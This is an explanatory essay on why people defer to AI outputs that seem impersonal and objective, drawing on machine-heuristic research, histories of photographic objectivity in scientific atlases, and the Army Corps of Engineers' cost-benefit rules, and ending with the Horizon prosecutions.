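# Why people defer to AI outputs perceived as impersonal and objective

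## What it means to defer to a source because it seems impersonal

People often judge a claim by who made it. For about twenty-five years, communication researchers and psychologists have asked whether people believe a computer more readily than they believe a person. They have proposed that people might do so partly because a computer seems to have no opinions and nothing to gain.

Suppose a tenant has burned a kitchen worktop and wants her whole deposit back. A friend tells her that the landlord may keep part of it to pay for the repair, but she doubts this. She then asks an AI chatbot and gets the same answer in nearly the same words. This time she believes it, although she has looked nothing up in between.

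The tenant has deferred to the chatbot. Deference means adopting a source's answer, wholly or partly, because the source gave it and not because one has checked the reasons. Most people defer many times a day, to sources such as doctors and timetables, and could hardly manage otherwise. Following an argument is different. If the chatbot had explained how the law treats damage and ordinary wear, and the tenant had checked the explanation and found it sound, the reasoning would have changed her mind, though she would still have deferred on what the law says. Real conversations mix the two all the time, which makes deference hard to measure.

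### Impersonal and impartial

A source is impersonal when its answers seem to come from a procedure rather than from someone with motives, an identity and personal judgement. It is impartial, or neutral, when it favours no side. A source can have either quality without the other. An insurer's computer that prices every policy by one formula is impersonal, but it can still charge one neighbourhood more than its claims justify. A grandmother who settles a quarrel between two grandchildren is a personal judge, because she knows both children and relies on her own sense of what is fair, but she may favour neither of them.

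The everyday word "objective" can mean either that no person made the decision or that the decision favours nobody, so it is easy to infer the second from the first. Historians of science use a narrower term, mechanical objectivity, for the ideal of producing knowledge by a fixed procedure that keeps the observer's judgement out. A procedure can meet that ideal and still favour some people over others.

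How a source seems is also separate from how it is. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, make this point about trustworthiness in general: people can distrust a system that deserves trust, or trust one that doesn't. Engineers can build a reliable system, but users form their own impression of its reliability, often from very few cues.

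### Four reasons to believe the chatbot over the friend

If the friend rents out a flat of her own, the tenant may suspect that she sees the matter from the landlord's side. The chatbot has no flat to rent out, so it seems to have no motive to slant its answer.

She may also think that the chatbot knows more because it has learned from far more text about tenancy law than her friend will ever read. This belief about competence can vary independently of any belief about motives, since a system can be both highly capable and deceptive. Everett and colleagues distinguish trust in a system's performance, meaning its accuracy and reliability, from moral trust, which concerns whether it is honest and means well.

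Or she may assume that the chatbot follows a rule and would have told the landlord exactly what it told her, just as a calculator would give them both the same sum. Chatbots are less consistent than calculators, since rewording a question can change the answer, but the assumption can influence her even if it is false.

The last reason is pride. Perhaps the tenant argued the point with her friend over dinner, and giving in now would mean admitting she was wrong. Researchers on politeness call what she stands to lose "face", which covers both the wish for approval and the wish to make up one's own mind. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) reasoned that a correction from a machine should sting less, because earlier work had found that people worried less about a computer's opinion of them than about a person's. People also resist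 when they feel that someone is trying to control them, and earlier experiments had found less of this resistance when the source showed fewer social cues.

Of these reasons for deferring, only the source's apparent lack of a motive and its use of a consistent rule concern impersonality. The tenant might defer to a housing lawyer, who is a person, because the lawyer knows more. She could also think the chatbot biased and unintelligent but still find it less embarrassing to give in to than a person. These different reasons can even lead the same people to prefer a human in one situation and a machine in another. *Study prompts new theory of human-machine communication*, a University of Kansas account of workplace research, reports that people often preferred a human co-worker when they felt expertise was important, and a machine when the question was simple or embarrassing.

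### The machine heuristic

Researchers usually call the impression of machine objectivity the *machine heuristic*, the mental shortcut of assuming that whatever a machine produces is objective, accurate and unbiased. S. Shyam Sundar, a communication researcher at Pennsylvania State University, introduced the idea in *The MAIN Model* (2008) to explain how young people decide what to believe online, where the source is often hard to identify. He suggested that they rely on cues in the technology itself. A cue, such as an on-screen note that a computer selected a story, brings to mind a rule of thumb that the reader already holds. The reader uses the rule to judge the story's quality quickly, and finds the story more or less credible as a result. This happens only if the reader notices the cue, the rule comes readily to mind, and the rule fits the case at hand.

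Sundar introduced the machine heuristic to explain an experiment he published with Clifford Nass in 2001. Participants read identical online news stories, which the experimenters said had been chosen by news editors, other users, the computer or the participants themselves. Participants rated the stories higher in quality when they thought the computer had chosen them than when they thought editors had. Sundar's explanation was that people assume a machine's choices are free from ideological bias.

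That is modest support for an idea that so much later work has used. Sundar wrote only that the heuristic was "probably" responsible. The overall favourite among the four sources was other users, who are human and opinionated, so participants may have been rating the editors lower as much as rating the computer higher.

Sundar also expected a humanlike appearance to weaken the heuristic, because a face or a voice makes people feel they are with another person. Current chatbots complicate that prediction because they are labelled as machines but write like people. Ballot and colleagues point out that the original evidence came from systems that recommend news, and they doubt that it applies to chatbots built on large language models, as most now are.

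People differ in how strongly they believe in the machine heuristic. In a 2019 experiment described by Penn State, Sundar and Jinyoung Kim gave participants either a machine or a human travel agent. Participants who believed strongly in the heuristic trusted the machine more, while the kind of agent made no difference to those who did not believe in it. Molina and Sundar (2022), in *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?*, added that some users apply a negative version of the heuristic, that machines cannot make nuanced judgements. Yang and Sundar (2024), in *Machine heuristic*, developed and validated a seven-item scale of how strongly a person holds the belief. They also identified six sets of descriptions of machines that make up the belief: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex.

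The list covers a wider mix of traits than the usual definition suggests. "Expert" is about competence, "rigid" is about following a rule, and "fair" is about taking no side. Two people could therefore get the same score even if only one of them thinks the machine is impartial.

A high score may not be specific to machines. In *Normalizing AI*, Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026) showed 233 people a short factual tweet, accurate or inaccurate, from either a human journalist or an AI news bot. Believers in the machine heuristic rated the source as more credible and more objective. Ratings of the journalist and the bot did not differ across the whole sample, but they did differ among strong believers in an analysis the researchers added afterwards. So a correlation between believing in the heuristic and trusting an AI's message does not establish that the AI label caused the trust.

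### Separating the words from the label

Testing whether people defer to a source because it seems impersonal requires giving them the same words and changing only what they are told about the source. Researchers call this information the source label, and it need not be true. The *label effect* is the difference in influence between identical content attributed to an AI and to a person. In experiments on advice, a positive label effect is called algorithm appreciation, which Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported in *Algorithm Appreciation*. A preference for a person's judgement is called algorithm aversion, which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) studied in people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes.

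But an AI and a person seldom write the same words. An AI's message may be longer or clearer, or contain more facts. The *content effect* is any extra influence that comes from what the message says, with the label held fixed. To measure the content effect and the label's effect separately, researchers show each kind of text under each label. In the invented example that follows, they record how far each group of readers moves towards a message, in points on a 100-point scale of belief.

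| | Readers told that a person wrote it | Readers told that an AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Text by a person | 6 | 9 |
| Text by an AI | 10 | 13 |

Comparing only the honestly labelled messages, 6 against 13, correctly shows that the AI was 7 points more persuasive, but it doesn't show why. Moving down either column changes only the text and adds 4 points, which is the content effect. Moving along either row changes only the label and adds the other 3.

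The effects can also cancel. If the AI label lowered scores by 4 points instead of raising them by 3, the top row would read 6 and 2 and the bottom row 10 and 6. Both correctly labelled messages would then score 6, and a simple comparison would find no difference between AI and person. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (2025) summarises an earlier experiment with a similar result, although it measured feeling heard rather than belief. The AI's replies made people who wanted someone to listen feel more heard than human replies did, but the AI label lowered the ratings, so correctly labelled replies scored about the same.

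Real results may not add up so neatly. If the bottom right cell were 17 instead of 13, the label effect would be 3 points on the person's text and 7 on the AI's, so there would be no single label effect to report. The total difference would be 11, and how it splits would depend on the order of the changes. Changing the text first gives a content effect of 4 and a label effect of 7, while changing the label first gives a label effect of 3 and a content effect of 8.

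Many experiments use a single text and two labels, because that takes fewer resources. This design can reliably measure the label's effect for that text, but not the effect of the content. Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, describe the same gap in research on pictures of faces, where some experimenters had changed only the image and others only the label. They paired each kind of image with each label and added faces with no label. An unlabelled condition is also useful for studying messages, because a difference in belief between the "AI" and "person" labels could arise if the AI label raises belief or if the human label lowers it.

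A label effect is limited evidence about deference because it measures only the difference in responses to two labels. If readers fully accept an answer under either label, the label effect is zero even though deference is complete. A positive effect also doesn't show which of the four reasons produced it, since the word "AI" can change a reader's ideas about motives, knowledge, rules and face all at once. To separate these reasons, researchers have to ask further questions. Ballot and colleagues asked participants whether the other side's position rested on an objective analysis, and whether its replies "undermined my sense of self-worth". Contrary to the researchers' predictions, the human label worked better, and participants found the AI label less neutral and more threatening to face.

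### Why surveys and choices do not settle it

What people say about trusting AI can differ from what they do. Everett and colleagues cite a cross-cultural study in which participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but revised their judgements by similar amounts after advice from either. Sundar had given one reason to expect such gaps. When a rule of thumb works automatically, people can seldom say why they accepted a message, and instead say that it felt credible.

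Letting people choose an adviser has a different weakness, which is that their choice can depend on whether they have read the advice. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) used dilemmas from the New York Times column The Ethicist to compare the columnist's advice with advice from GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. One group saw only the dilemmas and preferred to hear from an AI in 27.4% of cases. A second group read both pieces of advice, correctly labelled, and preferred the AI's in 46.8% of cases. A third group read the same advice without labels and preferred the AI's in 53.7%.

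Some of the jump from 27.4% to 46.8% may come from the wording, because the first group said whom they would rather ask and the second said which advice was more useful. The second and third groups answered the same question about the same texts, and the labels reduced preference for the AI's advice by about 7 percentage points, far less than the first group's reluctance would suggest. Both groups only judged which advice was more useful, and nobody measured whether the advice changed their own view of the dilemma.

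The same split appears in other research. According to *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (2026), people prefer to receive empathy from a human even though they rate the AI's empathy higher. In *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, Harvey and De Baets noted that two lines of forecasting research had reached opposite conclusions about algorithms. They suspected that the methods explained the difference, since one line had asked people to choose between forecasts and the other had observed how they used advice.

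In *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, Himmelstein and Budescu (2023) compared the advice people said they preferred with the advice that changed their forecasts. Participants forecast geopolitical events, and said they preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics. These preferences were unrelated to whose advice influenced them. How much they revised a forecast depended mainly on how far the advice was from their first estimate and how confident the adviser was relative to them.

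## Photographs in scientific atlases and the ideal of mechanical objectivity

Scientists began to trust machines for having no opinions long before computers existed. The historians of science Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison traced this attitude to the nineteenth century in *The Image of Objectivity* (1992) and, at book length, in *Objectivity* (2007). Their evidence comes from scientific atlases, the large picture books from which anatomists, botanists and astronomers learn what the standard objects of their field look like. No two livers or orchids are exactly alike, so atlas makers have to decide which ones to show and how. Many explained their decisions in a preface, and these explanations changed over two centuries.

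### From the perfect skeleton to the torn edge

In 1747 Bernhard Albinus, professor of anatomy at Leiden, published an atlas of the human skeleton and muscles. He cleaned and reassembled a skeleton, propped it up and checked the position of its hips, chest and collarbones against a very thin man who stood naked beside it. Albinus set up two grids at different distances from the bones to keep his artist from misjudging the proportions. The artist copied what he saw, square by square, onto a plate ruled to match.

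Albinus had picked that skeleton for its good proportions, and where it still fell short he improved it in the published picture, as a portrait painter might leave out a blemish. He wanted to show the perfect human skeleton, which might not exist in any one body. Only an anatomist with long experience of real bodies could know what it looked like. Daston and Galison call this ideal "truth to nature". An atlas maker's authority rested on his judgement, and colleagues would have thought him incompetent if he had faithfully copied a flawed specimen.

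In *Algorists Dream of Objectivity*, an essay on algorithms, Galison gives one reason for the change that followed. As the number of scientists grew, they published idealised specimens that contradicted one another. Scientists also began to suspect that experts saw what their theories led them to expect. In 1869 the botanical illustrator Walter Fitch warned, only half joking, that an artist who drew an abnormal orchid correctly might upset some authority's favourite theory.

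From about the 1830s, some atlas makers took pride in interfering as little as possible with their images, an ideal that Daston and Galison named mechanical objectivity. A botanist could pursue it without a camera, by tracing a leaf or by inking it and pressing it onto the page. In a chapter of Padovani, Richardson and Tsou's *Objectivity in Science* (2015), Galison describes how the Leipzig physiologist Otto Funke drew by hand what he saw through his microscope in the 1850s, including yellowed edges and bent corners that he knew came from the optics and the sample.

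Erwin Christeller went further in his 1927 atlas of healthy and diseased organs. He advised anatomists to send the publisher the actual slices of tissue for purely mechanical reproduction instead of making their own drawings. He granted that drawings had many advantages, and his colour process could reproduce only a crude range of colours. His slices had also frayed at the edges and lost some of their soft tissue. Albinus would have repaired this damage in the pictures, but Christeller left it in because he felt obliged to show the limits of the technique. He considered photographs far superior as proof, so he accepted pictures that were uglier and harder to learn from.

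Alexander Bruce made a similar sacrifice in his 1901 atlas of the spinal cord. He regarded lines and letters pointing out the cells as interference, so he printed the photographs without them, and students had to find the cells on their own.

### Why restraint counted as a virtue

Scientists admired restraint partly because it was difficult. In 1877 the German pathologist Rudolf Virchow told an audience that he had spent thirty years trying to rid himself of subjectivity and had not entirely succeeded. Scientists of his time saw such lapses as character flaws, like impatience, laziness or fondness for one's own ideas. In *The Moral Economy of Science* (1995), Daston argued that objectivity depends on feelings and values that scientific communities share and teach to newcomers. On her account, young scientists learn to feel uneasy about tidying up a result, much as they learn to use a microscope.

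Machines needed no self-restraint, because they did not tire and had no theory that could bias them. Daston and Galison write that machines offered "freedom from will". A camera deserves no moral credit for this, because it cannot do otherwise, but scientists who distrusted their own self-control saw that as an advantage. Atlas makers turned to mechanical methods largely because of this self-distrust, unlike the officials studied by the historian Theodore Porter, who adopted numerical rules in response to distrust from outsiders.

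### Trusting a worse picture

Early scientific photographs were black and white and often blurred, and many paintings looked more like their subjects. Photographs also showed the accidental details of one specimen, which could make it harder for a reader to recognise the next. Scientists could still have a good reason to prefer photographs as evidence, as a case from neurology shows.

In 1896 M. Allen Starr published an atlas of nerve cells, which he held were separate from one another however closely their branches interlaced. Earlier books had shown this in drawings, but Starr objected that every drawing involves some personal interpretation, so he used photographs taken through the microscope. An artist who agreed with him might honestly draw a small gap between two branches, while one who thought the cells joined might just as honestly close it. A camera might blur the same spot until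 nobody could tell whether there was a gap, but the blur wouldn't depend on which theory the photographer believed. A poor photograph could therefore be better evidence on a disputed point than a fine drawing, even if it was worse for teaching.

This reasoning covers only errors caused by someone's beliefs. A camera can mislead in other ways, as American surgeons found when X-rays began appearing in court. An X-ray is a kind of shadow, so its shape depends on where the operator puts the tube, the plate and the patient. One doctor warned in 1898 that an operator could exaggerate a deformity, on purpose or through carelessness. Surgeons feared that patients would use such pictures to sue them. Another doctor predicted that lawyers would call the pictures infallible and that some judges and juries would believe them. In 1900 the American Surgical Association advised its members to learn to read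 X-rays for themselves.

Those jurors would have been deferring to a picture because no person seemed to have made it. But the complaint comes from doctors with money and reputations at stake, and nobody measured how much the pictures influenced a jury.

### The judgement that remained

Every atlas maker used judgement. Even Christeller, who left torn edges visible in his pictures, removed dust and crack lines, and he gave the photographers and colour engravers detailed instructions. Rudolf Grashey, who made X-ray atlases in Germany, added a few outlines by hand where the photographic coating was uneven, and told his readers where he had done so. Someone also had to choose the specimen, prepare it, and decide which pictures to print.

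The English scientist Francis Galton tried to mechanise even the step from individual faces to a typical one. In 1878 he described how to expose one photographic plate to the portraits of many people in turn, so that their shared features would build up and the rest would fade. He applied the method to criminals, and claimed that it avoided the bias of artists, no two of whom would agree on a typical face. The blending was mechanical, but somebody had chosen the portraits, and a different set of criminals would have produced a different "typical" face.

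By the early twentieth century, some atlas makers were leaving readers to judge what counted as normal. Grashey printed many X-rays of unusual but healthy bones so that doctors could learn how much a normal skeleton may vary. From the 1930s, according to Galison, scientists in several fields openly returned to using judgement. Trained observers classified stars by their spectra more accurately and consistently than any fixed procedure of the time. In their 1941 atlas of the brain's electrical activity, Frederic and Erna Gibbs told readers to use measurements but also to develop a "seeing eye".

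Daston and Galison call this third ideal trained judgement. A doctor could learn to read brain recordings by taking a course, so trained judgement did not restore the authority of a genius like Albinus. The history also does not show that experts generally do better than rules. Galison's essay opens with a 1996 review by the psychologists William Grove and Paul Meehl, in which statistical and other mechanical predictions matched or beat expert judgement in 128 of 136 studies.

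### Two objections to the history

Daston and Galison's own examples suggest that the periods are not clearly separated. By 1733, artists working for the English anatomist William Cheselden were drawing bones with a camera obscura, which projects an image for an artist to trace. In 1774, William Hunter published engravings of individual women who had died in pregnancy and said that they showed each body exactly as he had seen it. *Picturing Objectivity* (2006), a summary by Galison, dates the mechanical ideal in atlases to the years between 1830 and 1930. Christeller's atlas, the purest example in their account, appeared near the end of that period, in 1927.

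Galison's later account answers part of this objection. In his 2015 chapter he wrote that the mechanical ideal "supplemented but did not eliminate" the older one, and called the sequence of three ideals an oversimplification. The 1992 article had also argued that the reasons scientists gave for a technique were what was new, and the early cases support this. Cheselden chose every pose himself and often corrected the drawings. Hunter preferred to show a single body partly because he found it more elegant, and he conceded that a picture combining several could be more precise. Neither man seems to have regarded his own judgement as a danger. The defence is persuasive, but it relies heavily on prefaces, where an author may claim an ideal that he followed only loosely.

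The philosopher Ian Hacking objected to the whole subject in *Let's not talk about objectivity*, another chapter of the 2015 volume. He saw no deep problem about objectivity itself. In his view, people use the adjective "objective" to rule out one or more of the many ways of failing to be objective in a particular situation.

Daston and Galison partly agree, since they define each kind of objectivity by the part of the self it excludes. They add that one kind can conflict with another. For example, a photograph may be free of an artist's interpretation, but it always shows its subject from one particular position. On either view, calling a source objective means little without saying which failing it avoids.

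### Photographs and language models

The appeal of a machine without a will has carried over to computing. In *Objectivity and Distant Reading*, the literary scholar Ryan Cordell describes noticing this appeal in his own research. He uses software to find texts that nineteenth-century newspapers reprinted, partly because scholars who search an archive themselves tend to find what they already expect. He would not call his results objective, but he admits that his argument for the software resembles the old argument for the camera.

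A chatbot has a similar appeal, because nobody seems to have composed its answer. But Christeller's pictures show a torn edge because light from the torn tissue reached the plate, and a large language model has no such link to what it describes. Its developers choose a mass of text and train the model to predict it. They usually train it further on people's ratings of its answers, and they write instructions that it receives with each question. If a tenant asks about her deposit, the reply depends on what people have written about deposits, what the raters preferred and what the instructions require. Even if the chatbot looks up the current law, it relies on documents that somebody wrote.

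Galton's blended portraits resemble AI outputs more closely than an ordinary photograph does, because they too combined material that people had selected. But Galton did not ask people to rate the blended faces and then adjust the process to produce more of the kind they liked.

The case for trusting a poor photograph therefore does not apply to a language model. Mechanical objectivity was supposed to keep out errors that come from people's opinions. The blur in one of Starr's photographs had nothing to do with anyone's opinion about nerve cells, but a model can make a mistake because a false belief is common in its training text or among its raters.

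The comparison partly holds, because the developers usually trained the model before the tenant's dispute began, and nobody adjusted it to help her landlord. That gives her some protection against an answer skewed to suit one side in her own case, but not against a general slant, which could arise if landlords and letting agents wrote most of the model's training text about deposits.

In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett (2024) describe how scientists can overlook a slant of this kind in AI tools. They examined published proposals for using AI to summarise the literature, stand in for human participants, analyse data and judge papers. Their term "illusion of objectivity" covers two false beliefs, that an AI tool has no standpoint and that it can represent every standpoint. In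 their account, the tool carries the standpoints of its developers and training data. Building one can involve hundreds of judgements, which scientists who only use the finished tool seldom see.

People who hold the first of these beliefs assume that an impersonal source is impartial, which would be a mistake even with a photograph. Messeri and Crockett point out that when nearly all scientists came from the same social groups, they made a similar mistake about themselves by assuming that their shared outlook was neutral.

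*Illusions of understanding* presents an argument, not an experiment, and does not measure how many scientists hold either belief. The danger also varies with the task. A laboratory can check an AI tool's prediction of a protein's shape, but there is no comparable check on its score for the merit of a grant proposal. Even with proteins, the developers' outlook may have influenced which ones anyone studied. Messeri and Crockett expect the illusion to persist as the technology improves, because it lies in users' beliefs about a tool, and they suspect that more humanlike tools could make it worse.

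Secrecy makes the hidden choices even harder to examine. Galison recalls that after the Second World War, Kodak and Ilford perfected a film that could record the tracks of subatomic particles. Physicists were delighted until the companies refused to tell them what was in the film, so they could never be fully confident that they understood the processes they were studying. Scientists who use a company's AI model are often in the same position, as Messeri and Crockett note, because the company may treat the model's details as a trade secret.

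## Cost-benefit rules at the US Army Corps of Engineers

Atlas makers turned to mechanical methods mainly because they distrusted themselves, but government officials have often adopted fixed rules because other people distrusted them. Porter made this argument in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) and summarised it in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996).

An official who commands respect can recommend a dam on his own judgement. If his rivals suspect him of favouritism, he is safer pointing to a calculation and saying that anyone who followed the same steps would have got the same answer. He can then no longer depart from the rule when he thinks it gives a bad result, but his opponents have much less reason to suspect him. Porter concludes that a profession's heavy reliance on impersonal rules can be a sign of weak authority.

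Porter uses American accountants as an example. In the 1920s and 1930s, some of their leaders argued that a company's figures often mislead without an expert to interpret them. Regulators feared that investors would lose confidence unless every company used the same categories, and the accountants largely lost the argument. Porter sees cost-benefit analysis, which adds up a project's advantages and disadvantages in money, in a similar way. He writes that economists who use it have "a kind of power grounded in a presumption of impotence", because people assume that the rules leave them no room to choose.

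### Opponents who asked for the workings

The Army Corps of Engineers plans and builds dams, levees and harbours for the US government. Early in the twentieth century, people usually accepted its figures on its authority alone, according to *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, a chapter in Porter's book. The congressmen who oversaw its work wanted projects for their own districts and seldom looked closely at its calculations.

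The Flood Control Act of 1936 allowed federal money for a project only if its benefits, "to whomsoever they may accrue", exceeded its estimated costs. Lohmann's *Cost-Benefit Analysis* (1997) explains that the requirement also helped members of Congress, who could turn away a colleague's pet project by saying that the Corps had to analyse it first. But Congress never specified how to calculate the benefits, as an engineer recalls in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Water Resources People and Issues*.

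The new laws also brought the Corps much more money, which attracted stronger opponents. Electricity companies regarded power from public dams as creeping socialism. They told Congress that the Corps had exaggerated the value of this power by ignoring how demand varies over the day. Railway companies made similar complaints about canals, which competed with them for freight. Both sent representatives to hearings that had once been friendly and made the Corps explain its traffic forecasts and its assumptions about interest rates. Porter writes that they won few of these disputes, but their questions made it much harder for the Corps to defend its discretion.

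### Two agencies, two answers

Other government agencies caused the Corps more trouble than the companies did. The Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams in the western states, both wanted to build the same large dam on the Kings River in California. Under a presidential directive, the choice of agency was to depend on whether the dam would do more for irrigation or for flood control. The two agencies measured benefits differently and got contradictory results. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the fight lasted more than a decade.

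In 1946 the agencies appointed a group to agree on common methods. Its final report, the Federal Inter-Agency River Basin Committee's *Proposed Practices for Economic Analysis of River Basin Projects* (1950), became known as the Green Book. An appendix compares the agencies' existing methods. The Corps charged 3 per cent interest on federal money and normally analysed projects over no more than 50 years. The Department of the Interior, which included the Bureau of Reclamation, charged 2.5 per cent and could use a period of up to 100 years. The Department of Agriculture charged 2 per cent and assumed that its works would last for ever.

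These choices could determine whether a project passed. Suppose each agency spread the same $100 million cost over equal annual payments. Leaving aside upkeep and resale value, the project would cost about $3.9 million a year by the Corps' method, $2.7 million by Interior's over a full century and $2.0 million by Agriculture's. If its benefits were $3 million a year, it would fail at the Corps and pass at the other two.

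The agencies also disagreed about what to count. The Corps measured farmers' extra income, while Interior added some of the income that other businesses earned from the extra crops. According to Lohmann, the Bureau could credit a dam with the value of the bread as well as the wheat, and even with larger audiences at local cinemas.

The Green Book recommended strict limits on such indirect benefits, but the Bureau of Reclamation rejected the limits, as Jiang and Marggraf (2021) report in *The origin of cost–benefit analysis*. They suggest that the Bureau may not have helped prepare the Green Book. However, the Green Book's staff list includes two of the Bureau's planners, so the Bureau evidently took part and still disagreed. In 1952 the Bureau of the Budget, which reviewed the agencies' plans, issued stricter standards of its own.

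### A day's recreation at $1.35

Standard methods still depended on somebody's judgement. Recreation was hard to value because a day beside a public lake has no market price. The Green Book criticised two existing methods. One counted everything visitors spent on petrol, food and lodging, and the other doubled the cost of the facilities. The Federal Inter-Agency River Basin Committee recommended "informed estimates" of what the facilities were worth to visitors, but left open who would make them.

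One such estimate was for the Tocks Island Dam, which the Corps planned for the Delaware River. Congress authorised the dam in 1962, and the Corps sent Congress an updated calculation every year. In 1976 Bradford and Feiveson worked through a recent version in *Benefits and Costs, Winners and Losers*. The Corps expected benefits of $29.0 million a year and costs of $18.3 million, a ratio of 1.6. Recreation was the largest benefit, at $11.7 million, while flood control came to only $3.8 million.

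The Corps calculated the recreation figure by multiplying the expected number of visitor days by $1.35. That value was an average from an official schedule, which put a day's sightseeing at $0.65, a day's swimming or picnicking at $1.50 and a day's hunting at $2.50. Bradford and Feiveson call the $1.35 a "political number". The federal agencies and Congress seem to have settled on values high enough to give recreation some weight, but not so high that they far outweighed the other benefits and made the calculation look ridiculous. The first director of the recreation area thought the values could just as well have been ten times higher.

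The ratio also depended on the discount rate, which sets how much less a dollar is worth for each year one has to wait for it. A higher rate counts against a dam, because most of the costs come at the start and the benefits arrive over decades. Congress had fixed the rate at 3⅛ per cent for projects of this age and at 5⅝ per cent for newer ones. If every other figure stays the same, the ratio changes as follows:

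| Value of a day's recreation | Ratio at 3⅛ per cent | Ratio at 5⅝ per cent |
|---|---|---|
| $0.65 (the official value for sightseeing) | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| $1.35 (the value the Corps used) | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| $13.50 (ten times higher) | 7.3 | 4.9 |

The dam passed at the older rate with any of these values, but at the newer rate it would have failed if a day's recreation had been valued at less than about $1.18.

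A congressman who received the ratio of 1.6 saw none of this, because the Corps did not publish its assumptions until 1974. Bradford and Feiveson write that Congress paid little attention to a ratio comfortably above one. Auditors examined the recreation benefits once, in 1969, after a new estimate of them helped raise the dam's total benefits from $14.4 million to $22.9 million in a single year. They objected that the Corps had counted facilities away from the reservoir. They also estimated that the area already had 1.2 million visits a year, while the Corps had put the number at 183,000. The Senate took no action, and the Corps essentially ignored the findings.

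Engineers found recreation easy to include once it had a price. In *Gilbert F. White*, an interview for the Corps' oral history, the geographer Gilbert White recalled that they needed only a count of visitor days and an economist's value for each. The alternative, he said, was to study how a new lake would change the surrounding community and its land use. Some important benefits never received a price. The calculation for the dam, which the Corps never built, left out the lives it might save from floods, although Bradford and Feiveson thought saving lives was a main reason to spend money on flood control.

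### Engineers and actuaries who kept their discretion

French engineers had worked out much of the theory a century earlier. They belonged to the Corps des Ponts et Chaussées, a state body founded in 1716 that built roads, bridges and canals. In 1830 Henri Navier proposed that the state should pay for public works only if their total benefits exceeded their total costs. In 1844 Jules Dupuit showed how to measure what a bridge is worth to its users beyond the toll they pay, an amount economists now call consumer surplus.

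But the French engineers never turned these ideas into an official standard for choosing projects. Jiang and Marggraf attribute this largely to the engineers' legally recognised monopoly, since no rival agency could force them to settle on one method. French decision-makers could also consider factors they could not quantify, such as security and reliability.

In *Trust in Numbers*, Porter describes how British actuaries, who calculate risks for insurers, told a parliamentary committee in 1853 that no fixed formula could establish whether a life insurance company was sound. They wanted the public to rely on the judgement of experienced actuaries.

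The French comparison suggests that mathematical skill alone does not lead officials to adopt binding rules. It fits Porter's argument but cannot isolate the effect of distrust, because the two countries' engineers differed in other ways. The French engineers planned transport, had more academic training and exchanged ideas in an internal journal. Jiang and Marggraf think these exchanges encouraged a variety of methods.

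### A prediction about deference

Porter's history mainly explains why officials adopt rules, but it also suggests that an impersonal source should influence people most when they distrust the human judgment available to them. A chatbot's apparent lack of a motive should therefore sway the tenant more if her only other adviser is a friend who is a landlord than if she already trusts a housing lawyer.

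Researchers can test whether distrust explains the label effect by also measuring how much people trust the human. If it does, the AI label should help more as that trust falls, and some experiments on hiring and admissions have examined this. If the label helps just as much among people who trust the human, distrust cannot be the explanation. The distrust also has to be about the human's motives, since someone who only doubts the human's competence may prefer a machine because it seems to know more.

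The electricity companies did not accept a cost-benefit ratio merely because it was calculated, since the Corps had calculated it. People who distrust an institution may likewise distrust its software if they think the institution can steer the result. For example, an employer with a reputation for favouritism might gain little trust by announcing that its own program now chooses whom to hire.

Preferring a rule to a distrusted judge can be sensible. In an interview with the magazine Triple Canopy that began in 2017, Porter warned against idealising a welfare system in which a few officials decide who is in need. Those officials may respond to the suffering of people close to them, which would be especially bad for anyone they see as different. He would still let professionals use some discretion in applying the rules.

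### How much the rules constrained anyone

A critic could reply to Porter that the rules hardly constrained the Corps. In 1945 Congress pressed the Corps to justify a Maryland dam it had previously rejected. Lohmann reports that the Corps raised the dam's benefit-cost ratio from 0.37 to 1.5 in only a few days by adding benefits such as cleaner water and more power downstream. In the same decade it judged three other projects worthwhile despite ratios between 0.53 and 0.82. On this view, political power determined which dams were built, and the figures only made the decisions look impersonal.

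Explicit rules also failed to win trust in some later disputes. In 1968 the British government appointed a commission led by a High Court judge, Mr Justice Roskill, to choose a site for a third London airport. After the parties agreed on its methods, the commission carried out the most thorough cost-benefit study Britain had seen. Critics ridiculed the study for pricing a Norman church at its fire-insurance value of £50,000, and in 1971 the government rejected the recommendation with little difficulty.

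Porter can answer much of this. He never claimed that judgement had disappeared, and he wrote that accountants' routine calculations conceal many acts of it. The Maryland dam came before the agencies tried to agree on common methods, and such flexible arithmetic gave rivals a reason to demand shared ones. Even a rule that officials could bend gave their opponents something specific to attack. A railway company could challenge a freight forecast in a hearing more easily than an engineer's instinct.

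A stronger objection to Porter's distrust explanation is that rules are useful even among people who trust each other. Planners with dozens of possible dams need a common measure to compare them. According to Bradford and Feiveson, the Corps used its first study of the Delaware basin in this way, and the Green Book gave easier comparison between agencies as one reason for uniform methods. The growth in spending after 1936 would have increased that need even without distrust. Porter's explanation accounts better for the timing, because the drive for uniformity followed public feuds such as the one over the Kings River. But the history of one agency cannot show how much of the change came from distrust and how much from the larger number of projects.

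### The Horizon prosecutions

In a British case, courts trusted a computer's records over the people who disputed them. The Post Office began introducing Horizon, a Fujitsu accounting system, in its branches in 1999. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office held the branch manager responsible and often prosecuted. Courts in England and Wales presumed that a computer had been working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and managers seldom had access to the technical records that could have provided it.

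Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, denied stealing and blamed Horizon at her trial in 2010. The jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. In 2019 the High Court found that faults in Horizon could create false shortfalls, and in 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed her conviction along with 38 others. Across the United Kingdom, courts had convicted more than 900 people in cases linked to Horizon. In 2024 Parliament passed a law that quashed most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland.

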